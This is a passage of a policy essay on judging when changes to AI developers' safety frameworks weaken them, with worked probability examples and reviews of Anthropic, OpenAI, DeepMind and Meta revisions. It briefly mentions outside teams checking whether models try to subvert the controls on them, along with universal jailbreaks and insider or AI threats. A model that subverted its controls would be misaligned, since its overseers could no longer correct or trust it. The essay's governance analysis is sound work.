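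Anthropic also chose the timing, and a commitment matters most when restraint is unwelcome, such as when a rival has just released a better model. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about AI more than he argues for it. Outsiders cannot tell how close he is to changing his mind.

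### A recommended rule

The same-failure rule is the best of the three, with some conditions to stop developers from claiming credit too easily:

An improvement elsewhere in the framework never changes the result of the screening test. At the evaluation stage, it counts toward offsetting a weakened commitment only if it protects against the same failure, binds the developer at least as firmly, goes beyond existing practice and law, and takes effect no later than the weakening.

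The evaluator should write down, in one sentence, the failure that the weakened commitment was meant to prevent before looking at the improvements. Otherwise the evaluator may define the failure so broadly, for example as "poor management of catastrophic risk", that every improvement counts. The rule also gives developers less reason to bundle a weakened commitment with popular additions.

Under this rule, the promise to keep ASL-3 protections would offset part of what Anthropic removed, and so would the Roadmap if its goals were binding, but the reports and external review would not. A substantial loss would remain, so the decision would go to an external reviewer. The reviewer could still approve version 3.0 for the reasons Williams and Freund give, and could take the reports into account. The review need not have caused much delay because, according to Thomas, staff could already read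 early discussion of such a policy in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic adopted it.

The best argument against the rule is that the public cares about total risk, whatever its source. Suppose a developer faces a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe from misuse and a 4% chance from stolen weights. It moves staff from misuse filters to security, which raises the first figure to 1.5% and cuts the second to 2%. The total falls from about 5% to 3.5%, yet the change still goes to review because the rule doesn't count the security gain. A three-month wait would expose the public to nearly 0.4 percentage points of avoidable risk.

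The objection is even stronger if the old commitment was empty. If Anthropic was never going to pause, the rule requires it to compensate for protection that did not exist. Companies might respond by leaving promises in their frameworks that they do not expect to honor, which would mislead readers more than openly deleting them.

If developers could measure these risks precisely, the argument from total risk would probably be the stronger one. They can't yet, and a developer that wants to loosen a rule can choose estimates that make the trade look good. Much of the delay is also avoidable, because a developer can strengthen its security immediately and wait for review only before it weakens the filters. That isn't possible when the same staff have to do both jobs, and the rule then works well only if reviewers are fast.

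## What evidence should justify loosening a miscalibrated commitment

A developer may argue that it owes no offset for weakening a commitment because the old one was miscalibrated. This claim can be right, since companies wrote the first frameworks before any model had the capabilities those frameworks describe. Anthropic concedes in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it chose one early trigger in "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the dangers. But a developer that just finds a commitment burdensome can make the same claim, so the evaluator has to establish what the developer is claiming and what would show it to be true.

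### Four different claims

Sometimes a threshold is a poor indicator of harm. Anthropic's early trigger was a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company turned it into a "checkpoint" that prompts further tests, because it no longer believed that such a model needed ASL-3 safeguards. To support a claim like this, a developer could study models that have crossed the threshold and show that they add little danger. It should also look for dangerous models below the threshold, since a poor indicator can miss danger as well as overstate it.

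Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is a more recent example. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crossed it if it could significantly help create weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19. In May 2026, the threshold became stricter in one respect, because damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough. It also became looser, because the model must now be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. This requirement rests on the assumption that scarce expertise is the main barrier to such weapons. Outside biosecurity experts could test that assumption by studying past weapons programmes, or by having teams attempt harmless versions of the work with and without a specialist.

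A developer may instead claim that a test gives false alarms, but many false alarms do not prove that a test is bad. If 2% of models are dangerous, a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will be right in only about 16% of its alarms. To justify loosening the test, the developer would need records of flagged models that testers cleared after thorough study, and evidence that the looser test still catches dangerous models.

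OpenAI could soon collect such records for its safeguards against misuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and stop the task. If outsiders classified a random sample of the stopped tasks, they could estimate the false alarm rate. Whether that rate is too high depends partly on how much a stopped task matters compared with a missed attack.

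A claim that a safeguard's burden outweighs its protection needs figures for both. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in 2025, it argued only that the protection was worth little. In its view, biological misuse would involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and they would more likely get one through a universal jailbreak (a single trick that defeats a model's filters on many kinds of request) than through theft. It concluded that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk. This is plausible, but a thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The argument depends on how likely such a theft is, and Anthropic did not estimate that likelihood in its changelog.

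Finally, a developer may say that it cannot meet a commitment. This is rarely true of a promise not to proceed without a safeguard, because the developer can keep it by not proceeding. The claim usually means that keeping the promise would take too much time or money. Anthropic's commitment to a sixfold buffer came closer to being impossible to keep, because the company had no technique that could predict buffers confidently. Failed attempts by several teams, including some outside the company, would support a claim of impossibility. Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them", and the same rule would suit commitments.

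Cost can be a good reason to change a rule. A developer whose real argument is about cost should say so and disclose the figures, because an experiment that shows whether a threshold tracks a harm cannot settle how much risk the public should bear to save the developer money.

### What a developer's word is worth

Suppose a developer claims that one of its commitments is miscalibrated, and a reader starts out thinking this is as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that the developer would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, because looser rules save it money either way. Across 100 true cases and 100 false ones, the developer would make the claim 150 times, and it would be true in 90 of them. The claim should therefore raise the reader's confidence only from 50% to 60%.

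Now add an independent test that is four times likelier to confirm a true claim than a false one, say 80% against 20%. It confirms 72 of the 90 true claims and 12 of the 60 false ones, so a confirmed claim is true 86% of the time. A second independent test of the same quality would raise this to 96%. In general,

odds after = odds before × *t* / *f*,

where *t* is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and *f* the chance if it is false. The ratio is 1.5 for the developer's word and 4 for each test.

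These numbers are invented, but the ratio helps in deciding which evidence deserves weight. If a developer would make the claim whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the developer's statement is no evidence for the claim. Tests also lose value if the developer chooses which ones to report. A developer that ran three tests and reported the most favourable could show a confirmation for 99% of true claims and 49% of false ones, so the reader should be 75% confident instead of 86%.

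A developer's statements can be accurate and still give readers the wrong impression. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A reader of the public version would have thought the speedup was further below 2.

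METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also criticised Anthropic's February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. The conclusion may still have been right. METR later agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low.

### A graded standard

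The proposed standard asks for three kinds of evidence, and for more of it when a model is near the threshold.

Evidence for loosening a commitment should date from before any of the developer's models came near the threshold, when the developer had less reason to want a particular answer. Publishing the results at the time, or depositing them with an outsider, would prove the date.

Before it changes the commitment, the developer should also state what it expects to observe if the commitment is miscalibrated, by when, and which result would prove that prediction wrong. This prevents it from running several tests and then choosing the most favourable. Anthropic already does something similar for its Roadmap. In February 2026 it set a goal of matching the combined success at finding jailbreaks of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses. It gave a target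 date of 1 January 2027 and a way to judge success, and said its confidence was moderate. In October it reported that it had met the goal early. Anthropic graded its own work, but readers can compare the result with the original wording.

Independent replication means that someone outside the company chooses the method, sees the underlying data and can publish the conclusion. Recent reviews meet these conditions only in part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review for METR, though it redacted nothing and they kept their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave much wider access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence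 could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, so the assessment is much stronger evidence than the developer's word, but readers cannot check how METR reached those conclusions.

A model is near a threshold if it has passed the warning threshold, if tests cannot rule out that it has crossed the threshold itself, or if it could cross it before the next scheduled test. At that point, the developer has the most to gain from a looser commitment, and a mistake could do harm soonest.

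The table applies the standard to permanent changes and to provisional ones, which lapse on a fixed date.

| Type of change | No model near the threshold | A model near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional | Evidence that predates the need, a stated prediction and one independent replication | Not allowed |
| Permanent | The same, plus a second replication and a prediction that has come true | The same, plus a third replication, because the developer's word counts for almost nothing |

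The invented figures above determine how many replications are needed. If passing a harmful change is twenty times as bad as a needless delay, an evaluator should be about 95% sure of a miscalibration claim before accepting a permanent change. The developer's word and two good tests give 96%. Without the developer's word, two tests give only 94%, so the evaluator needs a third, which raises the figure to 98%.

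### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic repeatedly changed this threshold in 2026 while its models were getting closer to it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic writes that it is getting harder to rule out that its models can do an entry-level researcher's work |
| 24 February | Version 3.0 introduces a threshold based on doubling the pace of AI progress |
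| 2 April | Version 3.1 specifies progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 8 July | Version 3.4 requires a doubling against the fastest past pace as well as the expected one |
| 10 November | Anthropic declares the threshold met |

By April, the policy had dropped its entry-level researcher threshold. The remaining threshold would be crossed if a model replaced all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubled the pace of progress in a way that "could lead to even greater acceleration". In July, the policy changed "could lead" to "seems likely to lead" and added a comparison with the fastest past pace. These changes can only make the threshold harder to reach.

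Anthropic justified the July edits by saying that a steady pace of progress might continue, which amounts to a claim that the old wording did not track the harm. That may be correct, but the changelog contains only reasoning and no data. Anthropic did not predict what it would observe if the new definition were better, and METR's later work assessed the company's progress, not the new wording.

Models were also close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from 15 July, one week after the revision took effect, had crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. But nobody could confidently rule it out, so the July change fails the standard.

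On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, almost certainly the threshold for automated research. Zinner quotes a securities filing from 10 November in which Anthropic "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

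The declaration is evidence that Anthropic did not move the threshold in July to avoid crossing it, since a company with that aim would be unlikely to announce four months later that it had crossed. The declaration also fits Anthropic's argument that developers report more candidly when crossing a threshold has milder consequences for them. Crossing this one no longer requires a pause. As Williams and Freund explain, it commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. These include keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats from staff and AI systems.

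The new wording may still have delayed the declaration. Shortly before the filing, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic could settle how much difference the July edits made by publishing its assessment under both the old and new wordings.

Outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the declaration that a threshold has been crossed. These forecasts would be too weak to justify loosening a commitment, but a developer should need less evidence to make such a declaration, because a mistaken one usually results in extra precautions and some lost time.

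### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, and announced eleven days later that it was rewriting its framework. According to Constantin, OpenAI believes the existing document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. There was no sign of the new text by early December, so it is too soon to say whether the rewrite loosens anything.

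OpenAI's stated reasons mostly support stricter rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses of its models with tools. It wants the new framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. In effect, OpenAI is saying that the old framework covered too little, and a developer needs no special evidence to add protection. OpenAI also judged Astra under the old threshold in September, when it could have waited for the new text.

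A revision can add monitoring in one clause and raise a threshold in another. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal. If OpenAI changed "many" to "most", or required a model to do both, Astra might drop back to High. The current framework requires safeguards during development only at Critical, so either edit could save the company money immediately.

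Such an edit would have to meet the strictest version of the standard, because Astra has already crossed the threshold. OpenAI would need evidence from before August that the old definition caught harmless models, and three outside teams would have to confirm it. The company says it intends to involve external organisations as its approach develops, and they could help most by testing Astra under both definitions and publishing the results.

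### Changes that expire

A high burden of proof can lock in early mistakes, because developers know least when they write their first commitments. Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky objected to Anthropic's earlier commitments on similar grounds. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

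Replication is also slow. METR published its findings about Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, almost four months later. Under the proposed standard, Anthropic might have spent much of 2024 and 2025 gathering evidence about self-copying models while preparing safeguards it considered unnecessary.

Provisional changes would meet much of this objection. A developer could loosen a commitment for six months after one independent replication, on these terms:

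- The old wording returns automatically at the end of the period.
- Until then, the developer assesses its models under both wordings and publishes both results.
- It can renew the change only with new evidence.
- It cannot use the change to justify an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights.

A short trial needs less evidence than a permanent change because it exposes the public to less harm. Suppose a mistaken permanent change would do its harm evenly over five years. A mistaken six-month trial would then do a tenth as much, so if the permanent mistake is twenty times as bad as a needless delay, the mistaken trial is only twice as bad. Under the earlier rule for choosing between review and approval, the evaluator can accept the trial if the chance that the claim is false is below one in three. With only the developer's word, that chance is 40%, which is too high. One independent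 test lowers it to 14%, which is low enough for a trial but not for a permanent change.

The calculation no longer holds when a model is near the threshold, because the harm could occur within the six months. The table therefore rules out provisional changes at that point, and some mistaken commitments will stay in force longer than they should. Developers can reduce this problem by looking for mistakes early. California and the EU already require a yearly review, which developers can use to question a threshold while their models are still well below it.

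## Which answers should trigger external review

After an evaluator weighs the offsets and evidence for a change, someone must decide whether the change may take effect. The proposed test has four ways to make this decision. The strictest gives an outside body a veto, which no developer appears to have accepted for its framework.

### Four paths

| Path | Trigger | Reviewer | Time limit | If they disagree |
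|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish with a list of changes | All four screening answers are "no", with evidence | The screener; staff and outsiders may challenge an answer for 30 days | List published by the day the change takes effect | If the developer cannot rebut a challenge within 10 working days, the old wording returns and the change goes to the evaluation stage |
| 2. Internal sign-off | At least one "yes", but the evaluation finds no discernible loss, or an offset for the same failure makes up for it | An officer with no part in release decisions or in drafting the revision | 10 working days | A refusal sends the change to path 3, and the chief executive cannot overrule it |
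| 3. External review with a published opinion | A discernible loss remains and no model is near the threshold; or the change affects the path 2 officer's own position | An outside body with no financial stake in the developer | 30 days from receiving the full file | The developer may go ahead, but its board must publish a reply to each objection |
| 4. External approval before the change takes effect | A discernible loss remains and a model is near the threshold; or the change affects the amendment procedure | An outside body named in advance, with another in reserve | 60 days, then 30 for the reserve body | The old wording stays; the developer may resubmit, or appeal once to the reserve body |

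A loss is discernible if the evaluator can detect it and trace it to the change. "Near" means the same as it does for miscalibration claims, so it includes any model that tests cannot clear. If a commitment, such as a testing interval, protects against several dangers, a model near the threshold for any one of them is enough to require approval.

"Unsure" counts as "yes" at every step. The developer holds the test results and can usually settle the doubt by sharing them. If "unsure" counted as "no", a developer could face less scrutiny by not running tests.

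Each change gets its own level of review unless it depends on another change, in which case both get the stricter level. Suppose a developer corrects a link, replaces a monthly manual check with a daily automated one that catches the same failures, and halves how often it tests for biological and cyber capabilities. The link correction only needs to be published, and the new check needs internal sign-off. The less frequent testing needs external approval even if the developer's models are close to only the cyber threshold. If the models are far from both thresholds, it needs only an outside reviewer's opinion.

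### Why the triggers sit where they do

A change with four well-supported "no" answers gives a reviewer little to do. The 30-day challenge period exists because screeners make mistakes and outside readers can catch them, as they did with the ambiguous research threshold in Anthropic's version 3.0.

Internal sign-off is enough when no loss remains and the officer signing off has no reason to want the change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could not fill this role, because that officer approves decisions about models and proposes changes to the policy. Nobody can sign off on a change to their own independence, so those changes go to external review.

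The choice between an opinion and a veto is harder. A veto matters only when the reviewer objects and the developer would otherwise have gone ahead. Let *p* be the chance that a change is harmful, *d* the chance that the reviewer objects to a harmful change, and *f* the chance that the reviewer objects to a harmless one. Let *H* be the cost of a harmful change and *C* the cost of keeping the old wording needlessly. If the developer is as likely to ignore a sound objection as an unsound one, a veto is better than an opinion when

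*p* · *d* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *C*.

Suppose 10% of the changes that reach this point are harmful, and the reviewer objects to 80% of those and to 20% of the harmless ones. If *H* is the harm from adopting a harmful change and *C* is the harm from blocking a harmless one, a veto is worth having when *H* is more than 2.25 times *C*. When a model is near the threshold, *H* might be twenty times *C*, so the case for a veto is strong. When no model is near the threshold, the developer has time to reverse a mistake. If the developer would reverse nine out of ten harmful changes before any harm occurred, the expected harm would fall to twice *C*, and a non-binding opinion would be slightly better than a veto.

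These figures are invented and the second result is close, so a reader who expects more harmful changes could reasonably want a veto in both cases. The table partly compensates for this by requiring the developer to get approval or restore the old wording if the reviewer objected to a change and a model later comes near the threshold.

OpenAI has a model at its Critical cyber threshold, and Anthropic has declared that its research threshold has been met. So for now, most changes that weaken their general commitments would need approval. This would be a heavy burden, but it would fall on the companies whose mistakes could do harm soonest.

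### Changing the rules for change

Any change to the amendment procedure needs external approval, even if it seems minor. Suppose raising a capability threshold requires external approval, but rewriting the decision table requires only internal sign-off. The developer could first rewrite the table so that thresholds need only internal sign-off, and then raise the threshold. With the paths numbered from 1 to 4, the real protection for any commitment is

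min(path for the commitment, path for the amendment procedure),

which in this case is 2, not 4.

The amendment procedure includes the four questions, the decision table, the definition of "near", and the rules for appointing, paying and dismissing reviewers. Even changes meant to improve it need approval, because it can be hard to tell whether they strengthen or weaken it. For example, adding a second approver weakens the procedure if either one's approval is enough, because the developer can go to the more lenient one. An approver could clear an obvious improvement in a few days. The approver should be able to refuse changes to the procedure but not impose them, because otherwise it could expand its own powers.

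Under the current policy, Anthropic's board approves changes "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, including changes to the trust's own powers under the policy. After consulting the trust, the board could withdraw the powers over external review that the trust gained in April 2026, although the trust's role in electing directors makes this less likely.

### Urgent changes

A developer needs an urgent route for revising its framework only when following the current wording has become dangerous. It doesn't need one to tighten a rule, because it can always do more than the framework requires. For example, if a framework requires a particular monitoring tool and the developer discovers that a flaw in the tool exposes its model weights, it should be able to switch the tool off that day.

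Such a change could take effect provisionally on four conditions:

- The path 2 officer records why the old wording is dangerous and notifies the external approver within 24 hours.
- The developer replaces the lost protection or stops the activity that the old wording protected.
- The old wording returns after 30 days unless the approver has accepted the change, and the developer cannot renew it.
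- In the meantime, the developer takes no irreversible step that relies on the change and leaves the amendment procedure alone.

The notice deadline matches the one in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A rival's release or a planned launch would not count as urgent, because neither makes the old wording dangerous.

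A developer can still use this route when a model is near a threshold, but may not loosen a commitment on a trial basis at that point to support a miscalibration claim. The difference comes from the second condition, which in the example would require the developer to install another monitor or suspend the work that the faulty one covered.

### Who could review revisions today

Several outside bodies already examine AI developers, but none has the job of judging whether a revision weakens a framework.

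| Reviewer | What it examines | Does it review revisions? | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers under section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy | Risk Reports | No | Can publish criticism |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports and policy changes | The board consults it | Can request a review of a Risk Report or reject a reviewer, but cannot block a revision |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Models, training and monitoring | No | Can publish, within limits |
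| EU AI Office | Models and compliance with the AI Act | It receives them after adoption | Can act against a model or company, but does not approve revisions |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Compliance with state law | Only whether the developer published the new text and a justification | Report to the public and the state |

Section 3.6 first appeared in version 3.0 and has the best rules on independence. Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company and individual reviewers with close personal relationships with its staff. It also wants reviewers whose income and reputation do not depend entirely on AI companies. Reviewers have 30 days to comment on a Risk Report's evidence, reasoning and redactions. They may publish anything that is not confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. A reviewer could comment on the part of the report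 that describes policy changes, but Anthropic does not ask for this in section 3.6.

Anthropic also commissions a third-party review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the board consulted the trust about a revision, but the policy limits the review to compliance, "not substantive outcomes".

The trust is closest to being an approver, since changing "in consultation with" to "with the approval of" would give it a veto over revisions. It would need its own technical advisers, because it relies on the company's briefings. It may also be reluctant to use its powers. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested an external review of the August 2026 report.

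### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced agreements with four organisations. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

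The fourth organisation, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It has six weeks from early December to assess some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

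OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and none of the four has announced any work on it. Their findings could still help a reviewer judge whether the rewrite fits what OpenAI's models do.

The access would be too narrow for reviewing a revision, because a reviewer needs to ask the drafters why they made each change. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes this criticism and OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary programme but finds it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's September promise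 of employee-level access.

### What regulators and auditors could add

The EU AI Office sees more framework revisions than any other outside body, because companies that signed the EU's code of practice must send it each update soon after approving it. Companies can revise their frameworks without the European Commission's consent. But under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its availability in the EU, so it could respond to a bad revision by acting against a model.

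Of the three US states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an independent audit (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor, who has access to unredacted documents, reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

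The law also requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, so an auditor would check that a justification appeared on time, but the audit clause doesn't require the auditor to judge whether it is any good. The auditor also has to check whether the developer complies with its own framework, and a weaker framework is easier to comply with. A developer that deleted a demanding commitment in March could therefore get a cleaner audit in December. Illinois could close this gap by having auditors compare each year's framework with the last and list every weakening.

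### Cost, delay and scarce reviewers

Anthropic concedes that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing its Risk Reports. The same few groups also work for several companies. METR, for instance, assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Reviewing a revision takes less work than testing a model. Suppose each review takes three people one month, and each of the twelve developers with published frameworks sends two changes a year to outside reviewers. That comes to 72 person-months a year, or six people working full time, which is the size of Apollo's team at OpenAI. Many of them could come from other fields, since a nuclear inspector or an auditor can learn to spot a weakened commitment. Miscalibration claims are the exception, because outside teams have to replicate the developer's tests, which could take far more work than the review itself.

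Delay is the more serious objection to a veto. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in the 134 days from 24 February to 8 July 2026. Five consecutive 60-day approvals would have taken 300 days. A veto would reduce the flexibility that Dario Amodei has defended, but by less than the 300-day total implies, because improvements and harmless edits would not have to wait and reviews can run in parallel. A company could also show drafts to the reviewer early.

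Deadlines help only if missing one has consequences. Under path 3, the developer may go ahead after 30 days and state that no opinion arrived. Under path 4, the case passes to the reserve body, because silence should not count as approval. The NRC treats 60 days of silence as acceptance for some changes to quality assurance programmes, but it has inspectors who can revisit the change later. A private reviewer may have no inspectors, and a developer could benefit from choosing an overworked reviewer.

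### Reviewers who depend on the developer

A reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Illinois allows developers to pay their auditors but bars them from making the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most blatant financial pressure, but the developer can still choose a different auditor the next year.

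Even a reviewer that refuses payment can still have something to lose by being harsh. Transluce, for example, is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, but it hopes for broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI controls that access. Nothing suggests that this will affect Transluce's findings.

A shared fund would weaken the link between developers and their reviewers. Developers would pay into it in proportion to their size, and someone else would assign the reviewers for fixed terms. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, so the state could collect money for reviews in the same way.

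Control over publication matters as much as money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the participating companies had no right to approve the report, whereas some earlier agreements required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. METR adds that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. For a framework revision, this time could lead a developer to withdraw a bad clause, which would be good. The reviewer should still publish the original clause so that readers know what the developer proposed.

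### Opinions and vetoes

An opinion under path 3 cannot stop a determined developer, but it can influence one that cares about its reputation or wants to get the text right. For example, METR (2026) published two versions of its critical review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the second of which took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR still found the argument inadequate, partly because of the small sample and framing of a survey Anthropic had relied on. The review seems to have improved the report without settling the disagreement.

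A developer that accepted a veto voluntarily could later ignore it, so the veto needs something to enforce it. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under its law, and Illinois will do the same from 2028. If a developer wrote path 4 into that framework, adopting a change without approval would probably break the law. Putting path 4 in the developer's main policy might not be enough, because that can be a separate document, as it is at Anthropic. The penalty would also be small. Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but its law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

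## Applying the test to framework revisions from 2024 to 2026

Six past revisions are useful for trying out the whole test because they differ in size, developer and direction. Anthropic's version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, while most of Google DeepMind's changes to existing commitments in version 3.1 were improvements.

The test sorts individual changes, and a whole revision takes the strictest path that any of its changes requires. The developer could still publish its harmless edits immediately.

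The verdict also depends on how the evaluator treats doubt. On a strict reading, unclear wording counts as a loss, and a model counts as near a threshold unless the evidence rules it out. On a lenient reading, a loss counts only if the new text clearly permits something that the old text prevented, and a model is near only if there is positive evidence that it is. The proposed test uses the strict reading. (Zhu's strict and lenient rates are a separate matter, since they concern whether a developer announced a change.)

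### Six verdicts

In the table, path 2 is sign-off inside the company, path 3 is a published outside opinion and path 4 is outside approval. "Unsure" counts as "yes".

| Revision | Detection | Buffer | Safeguard | Authority | Strict path | Lenient path | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 3 | Pause replaced by interim measures |
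| OpenAI Beta to 2 (2025) | Yes | Unsure | Yes | Yes | 4 | 3 | External access made optional |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 3 | Threshold for AI research narrowed to actual use |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 | Pause commitment dropped |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | Unsure | Unsure | Unsure | Unsure | 4 | 2 or 3 | Security matched to other developers' models |
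| Meta 1.1 to 2 (2026) | Unsure | Unsure | Yes | Unsure | 4 | 3 | "Stop development" softened at Critical |

No revision passes the screen, and on the strict reading all six need outside approval. Six is an upper limit, because frameworks rarely record how close a company's models are to a threshold. An evaluator with the developers' test results might have moved some of these revisions to path 3.

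Anthropic's version 3.0 needs approval on both readings. Even a reader who thinks the pause commitment was never worth much would find clear losses. When it was released, Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating entry-level research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models with the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the obligation. Williams and Freund note that it also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation, perhaps because Anthropic now thinks them unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

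Anthropic's first major revision also gets four "yes" answers, partly because of some little-known changes. According to the changelog, Anthropic stopped promising to protect models at its lower security level against distillation attacks, in which an outsider trains a copy on a model's outputs. It also relaxed its original commitment (Anthropic, 2023) not to deploy a model at the ASL-3 level until thorough red-teaming found no risk of catastrophe. From 2024, access controls and monitoring were enough for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users.

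That revision contained a real offset too, because Anthropic would now treat any model it could not clear as having crossed the threshold. This default guards against the same failure as the sixfold buffer it replaced, so it would count at the evaluation stage. When Anthropic dropped the default in version 3.0, an evaluator who had accepted the offset in 2024 would have had good reason to reconsider the buffer's removal.

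On the strict reading, the 2024 revision takes path 4, because the testing gaps Anthropic had disclosed meant nobody could be sure that a model would stay below every threshold until the next round of testing. On the lenient reading, it takes path 3, because the company's judgement that the risk was minimal is enough.

For OpenAI, the lenient reading removes one of the losses, because the exemption for derived models could be read as covering only harmless ones. The loss of the old promise of external access still counts under that reading.

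The deciding change in DeepMind's version 3.0 is to the threshold for AI research. The older text, which Zhu reprints, covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, while the new text has only "has been used". A model that could speed up research therefore crosses the threshold only after somebody has used it that way. Zhu's note on the clause discusses the missing twofold figure and not this edit, but the edit matters more because a threshold that depends on past use cannot give advance warning. Even if DeepMind put such a model to work almost immediately, as it might say it would, staff would still have to wait for the acceleration to show up in their results.

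The verdict on DeepMind's version 3.1 is the least certain. Zhu counts six weakenings but quotes none, so the table relies on the clause about matching other developers' security, part of which may predate version 3.1. If the clause was new, the higher security level that DeepMind now recommends could offset it, since both concern theft of model weights. A lenient evaluator might then accept internal sign-off, unless one of the other weakenings was more serious.

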